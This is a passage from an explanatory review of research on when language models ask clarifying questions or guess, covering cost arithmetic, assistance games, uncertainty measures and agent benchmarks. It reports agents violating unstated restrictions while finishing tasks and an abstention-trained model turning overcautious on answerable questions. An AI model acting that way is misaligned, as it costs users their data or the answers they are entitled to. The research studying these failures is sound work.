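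Whether they should have asked more depends on the labels, which came from a weak forecaster. Given one message that led to a certain kind of next turn and one that didn't, it would rank the right one higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Keeping only its confident, correct predictions removes many of its errors. A deeper problem is that the labels record what one user did after one reply from an OpenAI model. If ChatGPT botched a clear request and the user complained, the request could be labeled as needing a clarifying question.

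Some of the examples are also debatable. For "What causes tailbone pain?", a short list of common causes followed by advice on when to see a doctor seems a good reply, but RIFTS marks it wrong unless the model asks a question. "I need to remove a heart" is a more convincing example, since the user could mean an organ, an icon on a web page or an accidental like on Instagram.

The researchers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54% by adding a prompt that told it to ask whenever a forecaster predicted trouble. This shows that even a small model can ask the right kind of question when something else decides the timing. It can't show that the timing was good by any independent standard, because a forecaster trained in the same way chose the test messages.

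### Other possible causes

Some of the reluctance to ask was there before preference training. In the experiments by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, Mistral asked clarifying questions in just 0.5% of turns after SFT, before any preference training on UltraFeedback. Before SFT, Llama asked them about as often as the human supporters did, and SFT lowered its rate more than DPO did. The example conversations used for SFT may therefore contribute as much as the preferences. Only about 12% of the samples from UltraChat had an assistant message containing any question, and a model trained to imitate such conversations would learn to ask rarely.

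Data collection could make this worse. OpenAI had its InstructGPT labellers skip very unclear prompts, which would have excluded many of the cases where a clarifying question was the best response. But *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on suitable conversations quickly taught Llama and Qwen models when to ask, though they still struggled to answer correctly afterwards.

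Pretraining text is another possible cause of guessing. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models without instruction training already tended to follow instructions, probably because the internet is full of instructional writing. This seems to conflict with the base Llama model's near-human rate of clarifying questions. Llama may have asked them because it was continuing a chat in which a supporter had already asked questions, which gave it a pattern to copy. A new user's request with no earlier conversation doesn't provide that pattern.

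Rewards that don't come from preferences can have the same problem. When a computer checks maths answers, a response that ends in a question gets no reward unless the developer adds a simulated user or a separate reward for asking. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious and lost a good deal of accuracy on them. Adding the penalty made it answer again. This is good evidence that rewards can shift a model between answering and holding back, whatever their source.

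Benchmarks can also push models to guess instead of ask if developers train for high scores on them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) deducts points for irrelevant questions. To avoid favouring models that simply make assumptions, it uses a penalty that starts small and rises exponentially as the user reveals more, rather than a flat one.

Finally, the company running the product may have told the model how to behave. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues didn't have the hidden instructions that Microsoft gave Bing Chat, and they acknowledge that such instructions can greatly shape a conversation. A one-sentence instruction to answer quickly could make a model ask fewer questions, and nobody could tell from the logs whether the instruction or the training was responsible.

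### Do newer models still guess?

Most of these results come from models released before 2025. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), though published in May 2026, also used mostly pre-2025 models. Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models correctly identified well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, they almost always did. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

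Su and Cardie conclude that the models can detect ambiguity in a question but don't show it, and they blame rewards that favour direct answers, though they didn't test that cause. The evidence that the models detect ambiguity is also weaker than it seems, because many of them called clear questions ambiguous too, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score perfectly on the ambiguous half. The test also asked for answers, so a model that gave one was following the instructions.

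*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) found a sharp difference between older and newer assistants. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests that each lacked crucial information, and o3 graded the responses of 25 assistants, deducting points for faults such as asking about something unimportant. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% and almost never asked for clarification. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, scored between 62% and 81%.

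Preference training therefore doesn't seem to make guessing inevitable, since developers still use preference labels. They may have added examples of good questions, changed their instructions to annotators, or rewarded asking in some other way, but they haven't published enough detail to tell. Sturgeon and colleagues found no consistent link between such behaviour and either general ability or training to follow instructions.

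An older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also did well on their test, scoring 67%, although models of that name hardly ever asked anything in RIFTS or in Su and Cardie's experiment. The tests differ, since Sturgeon and colleagues left something important out of every request. But the model's score also dropped with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant.

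Nobody seems to have repeated the Mistral experiment on a leading model from 2026, and outsiders can't, because they would need versions of the model saved during training. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but in sessions of up to 20 rounds set aside for clarifying what a piece of software should do. A model that asks many questions there might still guess when a user types "make this report shorter" and expects a report back.

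Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the model's best attempt to a delay to answer clarifying questions. A manager, for example, may find it easier to read a draft in two minutes and say what is wrong with it than to answer questions about it before it is written.

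## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

Whether that manager should get a draft or a question depends on how likely the draft is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong one causes. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess at the intent is right, k the cost of putting a wrong guess right, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. Guessing costs nothing when the guess is right and k when it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − p)k. Asking costs c every time. The model should therefore ask when

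c < (1 − p)k

Suppose the model is 70% sure that "shorter" means cutting sections, and the manager needs one minute to read and answer a question. If a wrong draft takes two minutes to fix, guessing loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes on average, so the model should guess. If a wrong draft wastes an hour, guessing loses 18 minutes on average, so the model should ask. Guessing and asking break even when a wrong draft takes three minutes and twenty seconds to fix. Because the model is equally unsure in both cases, a rule like "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" would make it ask in the first case, when it should guess.

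Answers don't always settle the matter. The manager may skim the question, or reply "cut sections" without saying which. If e is the probability that the model still gets it wrong after the answer, asking costs c + ek on average, and the condition becomes

c < (1 − p − e)k

With e at 0.1, asking about the hour-long mistake saves 12 minutes instead of 18, which is still well worth the minute it takes to ask. With e at 0.3, asking saves no time, because the model is as likely to go wrong after the answer as before it.

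If nobody can undo the mistake, k is the whole loss. An AI agent that overwrites the only copy of a report might destroy three weeks of work, or 7,200 minutes. Even if the agent is 99.9% sure, it should take a minute to ask, because the remaining 0.1% chance of error means an average loss of 7.2 minutes. But if a 1% chance of error remained after the answer, the average loss would still be 72 minutes, so the agent should also copy the file first, which makes k small.

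A mistake that the manager never notices takes no time to fix, but it can still do harm. Suppose the manager catches nine wrong drafts in ten and fixes each in two minutes, while the tenth reaches the board and takes two hours to sort out. A wrong draft then takes an average of 13.8 minutes to fix, not two. Guessing with a 70% chance of being right therefore loses about four minutes on average, so the model should now ask. A developer who estimated k from users' complaints would never count the tenth draft and conclude that guessing was fine.

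### Choosing among questions

A model can often think of several questions. One way to choose among them is by expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the user's intent before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it, weighting each possible answer by its probability. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty as entropy, in bits.

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the manager wanting sections cut, and equal probabilities to the manager wanting British or American spelling. The manager would give a clear answer to a question about either.

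| Question | Expected information gain | Cost of a wrong guess | Average saving before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| British or American spelling? | 1 bit | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |
| Cut sections or tighten the wording? | 0.88 bits | 60 minutes | 18 minutes |

The spelling question is more informative, but it isn't worth the minute it takes to answer. A question saves nothing if its answer wouldn't change the draft, however uncertain that answer is.

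*CLAIM* (2026) selects questions by information gain, measuring uncertainty in the answers to the request. For each candidate question, it simulates a user's reply, has several language models answer the original request again, and groups their answers by meaning. It then picks the question that most reduces the variation among the answers. This screens out questions that make no difference to the answer, but it gives a difference the user wouldn't mind the same weight as one that would ruin the report.

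The alternative is to choose by value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve what the model does next. The ask-or-guess rule is a simple case of this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the same account and traces it to principles Eric Horvitz set out at Microsoft in the 1990s.

### From calendars to assistance games

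In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, a program that estimated the probability that someone reading email in Microsoft Outlook wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned each option one value for a user who wanted the service and another for a user who didn't, and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value.

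If the right behaviour is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 in either case, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and open the calendar when it is above 80%. This is the same rule with k = 1 and c = 0.2. The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

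When it was unclear which day an email meant, LookOut could also show the whole week and let the user pick, instead of asking or guessing. For uncertain cases, Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. If "shorter" is ambiguous, a model could start by deleting a duplicate paragraph, which would be right on either reading.

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, connected this arithmetic to Clark's work on grounding. They suggested that people weigh the cost of asking now (c) against the cost of sorting out a misunderstanding later (k). Their Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for front-desk requests at Microsoft, estimated whether the visitor was talking to somebody else, the system had misheard, or it had heard the words but misunderstood what the visitor meant. It could then ask a question aimed at that problem. If visitors kept correcting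 its guesses about what they wanted, it became less likely to assume a goal in the same circumstances.

Both systems relied on their designers or users to set the value of asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game, now called an assistance game, in which that value follows from the goal itself. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what that is, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility.

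The robot does well only if the human gets what they want, so learning about the goal is useful whenever it leads to better actions. If the robot can ask questions, it will do so when the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking, without any separate reward for asking. A robot that is certain about the goal gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. But the robot might take this for a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, giving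 up 0.04 so that the robot will make 50 of each.

All this assumes that the human already knows the goal, but an undecided manager doesn't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes this assumption.

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) raised that to more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in a version of Minecraft where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The assistant gained a point for each correct block and lost one for each wrong block. When trained with PPO, it learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by training a network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, then planning ahead with those predictions.

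With a simulated player, the resulting assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper built 3%. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

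But this assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, so it couldn't ask questions. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can be useful while unsure of the goal, but it doesn't show whether the machine would ask good questions. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a version for language models, in which chat messages would be the actions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when to ask a clarifying question without training a new model. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts candidate questions, simulates the user's answer under each possibility, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It makes the same estimate for acting now and receiving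 a correction, and asks only if asking has the higher estimated value after costs.

In a cooking simulation where each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences. This was roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked one-eleventh as many questions. When it also saw examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a version that chose by information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions.

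REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that help only when asked together. The users were language models, and human users may answer less helpfully.

### How sure can a model be about intent?

The calculation depends on p, and a model can be unsure of its answer for reasons unrelated to intent. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) separates three sources of uncertainty, each of which needs a different response.

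| Source of uncertainty | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | An obscure fact with one right answer | Look it up, or admit not knowing |
| Several right answers | Name an animal that lives in the desert | Give any of them |
| Unclear intent | "Who won the championship in 2024?" | Ask which championship |

A common way to measure uncertainty is to have the model answer many times, group the answers by meaning, and see how widely they vary. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that this variation doesn't reveal whether the model lacks knowledge or the question has several right answers. A model that names heat, fuel and oxygen equally often as a part of the fire triangle may have learned all three, while a model that gives three different birthplaces for one person is guessing. On questions with several right answers,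 the usual measures of a model's lack of knowledge did little better than chance. A model that asked for clarification whenever its answers varied would ask people needless questions in these cases.

To isolate unclear intent, researchers have a model write out different readings of the request. Some methods then have the model answer each reading and check whether the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that counting the distinct readings is better than comparing answers. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give the same bad guess for two readings, which hides the ambiguity, or answer two wordings of one reading differently, which suggests ambiguity where there is none.

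Given one ambiguous input and one clear one, their method would identify the ambiguous one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that use answers. Chance is 50%, so both are weak. Their argument also doesn't quite fit the decision whether to ask. They point out that two ways of measuring height may pick out the same "tallest building in the world", and they count this as ambiguity that methods using answers fail to detect. But a clarifying question has no immediate value if both readings lead to the same answer. The ambiguity might matter later, as they say, if the user asks how tall the building is.

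A model also has to generate a reading before it can assign it a probability. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model with information about only the later film has no reason to ask which one the user means. Larger models could give more of the valid answers to such questions, but even the best fell well short of the full number. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model should choose its next move using the readings it can answer. That is reasonable, but a user who meant the 1967 film still gets the wrong name. The manager's board is a harder case because general knowledge wouldn't include it.

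Developers can also ask the model directly. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes a prompt that requests the probability that a question is ambiguous, but that probability is different from p. Nahum and colleagues give the example of asking whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, which is ambiguous because Canada and Australia have dollars too. Most people who ask it probably mean the American bill, so a model could be certain that the question is ambiguous and still be right to answer it without asking for clarification.

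If a model's estimates of p are well calibrated, guesses that it gives a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it out from 24 similar ones. The model gave the words of its choice an average probability of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. If a mistake took 20 minutes to fix, a model relying on the 97% figure would estimate an average loss of 0.6 minutes from guessing, and so would guess. With 53% accuracy, the average loss would actually be 9.4 minutes, so it should ask.

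Estimates were much better when the model was asked separately how likely each piece was. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15. Goloburda and colleagues also found that stated confidence worked well on ambiguous questions, at least for the two larger of their three small open models. But average calibration doesn't show which individual guesses are wrong. Given one right placement and one wrong one, the stated probabilities would identify the right one only about 65% of the time.

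Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became less certain, as they should, when instructions got vaguer. But when the tray held other pieces that fitted the description, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty hardly changed. They seem to respond more to how vague the wording sounds than to how many things it could mean. They also seldom acted on their uncertainty, asking for clarification on at most about a sixth of instructions.

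### Guessing and inviting correction

People partly follow this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) model the decision with expected regret, which is how much someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the simple case above, this is (1 − p)k. They asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. When people didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they asked more often if the list was long and tended to recite the whole list if it was short. A complete answer is another way to avoid both asking and guessing, as long as the listener doesn't mind hearing it.

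In a second experiment, with 118 people, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet". People rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask a clarifying question, on a 100-point scale, when the request could mean more than one thing. Having three cabinets instead of two made no further difference. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, had a smaller effect of about 4 points.

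Under the rule, asking about the cabinet would not be worthwhile, because opening the wrong one takes less time than asking. People said they would often ask anyway. That may be because asking takes no time or effort in a questionnaire, and Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary how much it took. In a real kitchen, most people would probably open a cabinet without asking.

Guessing is often sensible in conversation because a wrong guess is easy to correct. If saying "no, I meant the wording" takes no longer than answering a question, k is no larger than c, and (1 − p)k is smaller than c for any guess with some chance of being right. Asking always adds an exchange, but guessing adds one only when the guess is wrong. This matches the results for REVOIR, which asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other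 methods in that comparison.

People can also make a guess quicker to correct. If the colleague sends the manager two shortened pages before starting on the rest, a misreading wastes a couple of minutes instead of an hour. In the example at 70%, that makes guessing better than asking. LookOut similarly showed its proposed appointment in a form the user could edit before saving.

This depends on the person noticing the mistake, and Poelitz and colleagues found that people often don't. They showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle and asked whether the model had chosen the right piece. When people saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong placements, they accepted 36%.

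The researchers knew which placements were wrong, so they could express doubt about those. A model has to rely on its own uncertainty, and when Poelitz and colleagues used that to decide where to express doubt, people became more hesitant without judging any better. A description of what the model did avoids this problem, because the model can give one without knowing whether it was right. If the ten-page report comes with the line "I cut the background, the survey and the appendix", the manager can object before reading any of it.

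## How well do language models ask clarifying questions?

Knowing when a question is worth its cost doesn't help a model that asks bad ones. Suppose the colleague with the twenty-page report asks the manager which font to use. She gets an answer and still doesn't know whether to cut sections. Or she asks the right question, hears "cut sections", and tightens the wording anyway. To get anything out of a question, a model needs four skills:

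- noticing that the request leaves something open
- deciding to ask about it instead of guessing
- asking about the thing that matters
- using the answer

Most studies test one or two of these. If the instructions tell a model to ask questions, the results can't show whether it would have asked on its own. Counting its questions doesn't measure how good they are.

Models can notice that a problem has no answer and still give one. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on 2,600 unanswerable maths problems. The best, Phi-4, said the problem had no answer 45% of the time, and the worst, a DeepSeek model, 18%. But many of the wrong answers mentioned the issue in passing, including 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 42% of Phi-4's. These last two figures are rough, because the classifier that detected the mentions was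 right only 75% of the time. The prompt also told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have pushed them to supply one.

Early datasets covered parts of the problem. Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2021) pair vague search queries with clarifying questions and answers written by crowdworkers. Madureira and Schlangen class ClariQ's method as a form of overhearing, since the crowdworkers were continuing someone else's conversation. AmbigQA (2020) mainly tests whether a model can detect that a question has several readings, and it contains no clarifying questions. Its annotators judged about 56% of a large set of real Google queries to be ambiguous.

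### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

Since a question is hard to judge before anybody has answered it, three training methods let a simulated user answer first.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had GPT-4 invent 110 people. One is June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn and has a cat called Monet. GPT-4 then wrote an ideal reply for each of 25,500 pairings of a person with an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Training went as follows:

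1. The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw the request but not the description of the person. It held ten short conversations in which it asked questions and a larger model, playing the person, answered.
2. The researchers calculated how probable the original Mistral found GPT-4's ideal reply after reading each conversation, and kept the conversation that made it most probable.
3. The model in training wrote its own reply to the request, based on that conversation.
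4. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Mistral on the questions and the reply, and used this new version for the next round.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original model 72% of the time. Every training conversation contained questions, so the method teaches a model what to ask and how to use the answer, but not when to ask.

Most of the gain seems to come from using the answers rather than from asking better questions. When the original Mistral wrote replies from the trained model's conversations, they beat the replies it wrote from its own conversations only 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. Training on the questions alone was worse than no training, because the model lost its ability to reply and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies taught the model to make up facts about the user,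 because GPT-4 had seen the description and its replies included details that the conversation hadn't revealed.

GPT-4 generated the personas and the ideal replies, and also judged which replies were better. The 72% therefore partly measures how well Mistral learned GPT-4's standard for a personal reply.

Zhang and colleagues, who had suggested that single-turn labels teach models to guess, proposed collecting the labels later in the conversation. Annotators answer the model's question according to their own reading of the request, see how the model responds, and only then judge whether they got what they wanted. Several annotators with different readings do this, and the response that satisfies the most of them wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. In the experiments, language models acted as the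 annotators.

On AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 out of 100 when it answered directly and 36.5 when it always asked a clarifying question first. A version that could choose whether to ask did so on 57% of the questions and scored 29.1, a little over a third of the gain from always asking. A similar version of Llama 2 agreed with human annotators about which questions were ambiguous 54% of the time, against 52% for random choice. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and it knew the answer, at 62% against 55%. It seems to have learned to recognize when it needed help better than when a question was ambiguous.

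Asking also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, though these had nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user, unlike a real person asking the question, already knew the answer and could hint at it. GPT-4 was given the target answer when it wrote the user's replies. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can give a strong hint without naming it.

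In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) looked more than one answer ahead when rewarding a response. A simulated user continues the conversation from each possible response for up to a few more turns. The conversation's score rises with how close the result comes to the user's goal and how engaging another language model rates the conversation, and falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write. The response's reward is the average score over several such continuations.

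In one of their examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, neither of which the user wanted. The trained model asks a few questions first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's program, while the forward-looking reward strongly favoured the questions.

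Wu and colleagues compared their trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same model prompted to ask questions. With simulated users, the trained version solved 13% of coding problems, compared with 11% for the prompted version, and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5%. Its documents matched the target text slightly better, scoring 36.8 compared with 35.0. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is the average of these three relative changes, which makes the gains sound larger than they are.

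The trained model learned something about when to ask. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% before training. It asked more needless questions, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 7 percentage points to 25.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on people, which is unusual in this research. They paid 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original Llama and finished 10.4% sooner. People using a Llama that was only prompted to ask questions were the slowest, taking about 6% longer than those with the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". So people took longer with poorly judged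 questions than with none. However, the study required everyone to take at least eight turns, and nobody needed the document they wrote.

More recent methods reward the decision to ask and the choice of question separately. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their method rewards each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. It adds a separate bonus or penalty at the end that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information make software tasks fail, and trains a model to ask about those.

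How often a model asks clarifying questions is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask them. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained model asked about 86% of vague instructions and made the right decision on 84% of a mixture of vague and clear ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they made the right decision.

### Testing agents on incomplete instructions

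Agents that write software or run commands can do a lot of work on a wrong assumption before anybody looks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 500 real reports of bugs and missing features, all of which people had judged clear enough to work from. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user, answering only from the full report and saying so when the report didn't contain the information.

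In one experiment, the agent received either the full or the shortened report and was allowed to ask questions. Some prompts only mentioned this, while others stressed that asking was critical to success. The table shows the share of reports on which each model asked a question.

| Model | Mild prompt: shortened report | Mild prompt: full report | Strong prompt: shortened report | Strong prompt: full report |
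|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the strong prompt by asking more often when information was missing and less often when it wasn't. Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek asked less when encouraged to ask more. Qwen never asked, and this experiment can't show whether it missed the gaps or noticed them and continued anyway. The incomplete reports should also have been fairly easy to tell from the complete ones, because GPT-4o removed more information than people usually leave out.

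When the prompt required models to ask questions, every model fixed more of the problems described in shortened reports than it had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54%. Some of the remaining gap arose because models ignored the answers. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file needed changing, got the answer, and then searched the code for the file anyway.

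People often discover what they need to ask only after they have started a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, hides gaps in its tasks so that an agent finds them only as it works. The score is the harmonic mean of two measures: the share of questions that address a real gap and the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that asks ten questions and covers four of five gaps gets 40% and 80% on these measures, for a score of 53%. If it asked fifty questions and covered all five gaps, its score would fall to about 18%. Some agents held wrong beliefs and detected no gap, some recognised that they were unsure but still made the mistake, and some asked broad, imprecise questions. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of the score improved both its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of task it hadn't trained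 on.

Neither of these benchmarks shows what agents do when restrictions are missing, such as which files they may open. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks without prompting them to ask questions. Each task had a complete version and others in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were vague or missing. Nobody replied to the agents' questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the score of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average score on the complete version.

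| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both | Estimated gain from replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Agents that weren't told the goal often got stuck and asked, but agents that weren't told the restrictions finished the job and violated them. No run in that row succeeded, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of those runs.

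The estimated gain was just as small, at 3.1 points, when the instructions mentioned a restriction but left its scope unclear. Agents obeyed the restriction less than half the time in those cases and seldom asked about it. Blaming them seems fairer here than when nobody mentioned the rule, because they had something to ask about.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar pattern in how agents handled instructions for managing software systems. They asked more often when it was less clear which item to act on, such as which of several failed workspaces to delete, but not when the instruction's purpose was vaguer or a mistake would do more damage. The paper's explanation is that an agent that can see three workspaces has an obvious question to ask, whereas a vague purpose doesn't suggest one. That is plausible, but it means the agents were not following the ask-or-guess rule, under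 which an agent has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more damage.

How often an agent asks also depends heavily on its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and runs its commands. In *AM-Bench*, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks on average, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that one small model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, and suggests that an explicit tool for asking the user was the reason. A developer could probably change how often an agent asks without retraining it, although asking more often wouldn't necessarily lead to better questions.

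The most demanding of these tests is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. Agents are instructed to question a simulated client until they are ready, and then have to build the software without further help. The test therefore shows a good deal about what agents ask and how they use the answers, but not whether they would ask unprompted. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60.

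For two of the weaker models, Li and colleagues also ran the tasks with no client and with the complete requirements up front.

| Tasks passed out of 100 | No client | After asking the client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions helped Luna greatly, but it still passed 26 fewer tasks than when everything was written down. Misunderstood answers explain only part of that gap. When Li and colleagues quizzed the nine models on requirements the client had fully disclosed, the models got 3% to 6% wrong. Partial answers and coding mistakes account for some of the rest, but much of the shortfall probably comes from things the model never asked about.

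The test also stops allowing questions earlier than real clients would. In the original Upwork conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first message came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The other 31% came up later, when an agent in this test could no longer ask questions.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Benchmark designers choose how many tasks have missing information, so how often models ask questions on benchmarks is a poor guide to everyday use. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy reports figures from real work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex goals, Claude stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The comparison draws on 500,000 sessions, according to captions reposted by MarketNews.

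That is far above the 2% of turns in which the older chat models asked clarifying questions, but the two figures measure different things. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* lists Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude stopped. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops, collected diagnostic information in 21%, and clarified a vague request in only 13%. If those shares hold for the hardest goals, Claude asked about vague requests in roughly 2% of turns there too. Some of the choices between approaches must also be questions about intent, such as "cut sections or tighten the wording?" Including all the choices between approaches would bring the figure to nearly 8%.

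These rates can't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, but users' reasons for interrupting give a hint. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context. Claude presumably should have asked for it in some of those cases, though in others the user may have mentioned something Claude was about to look up. The Decoder reports that new users tend to approve each step, while experienced ones let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong, so a low interruption rate can result from close supervision as easily as from good work.

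### Are these questions like human repair?

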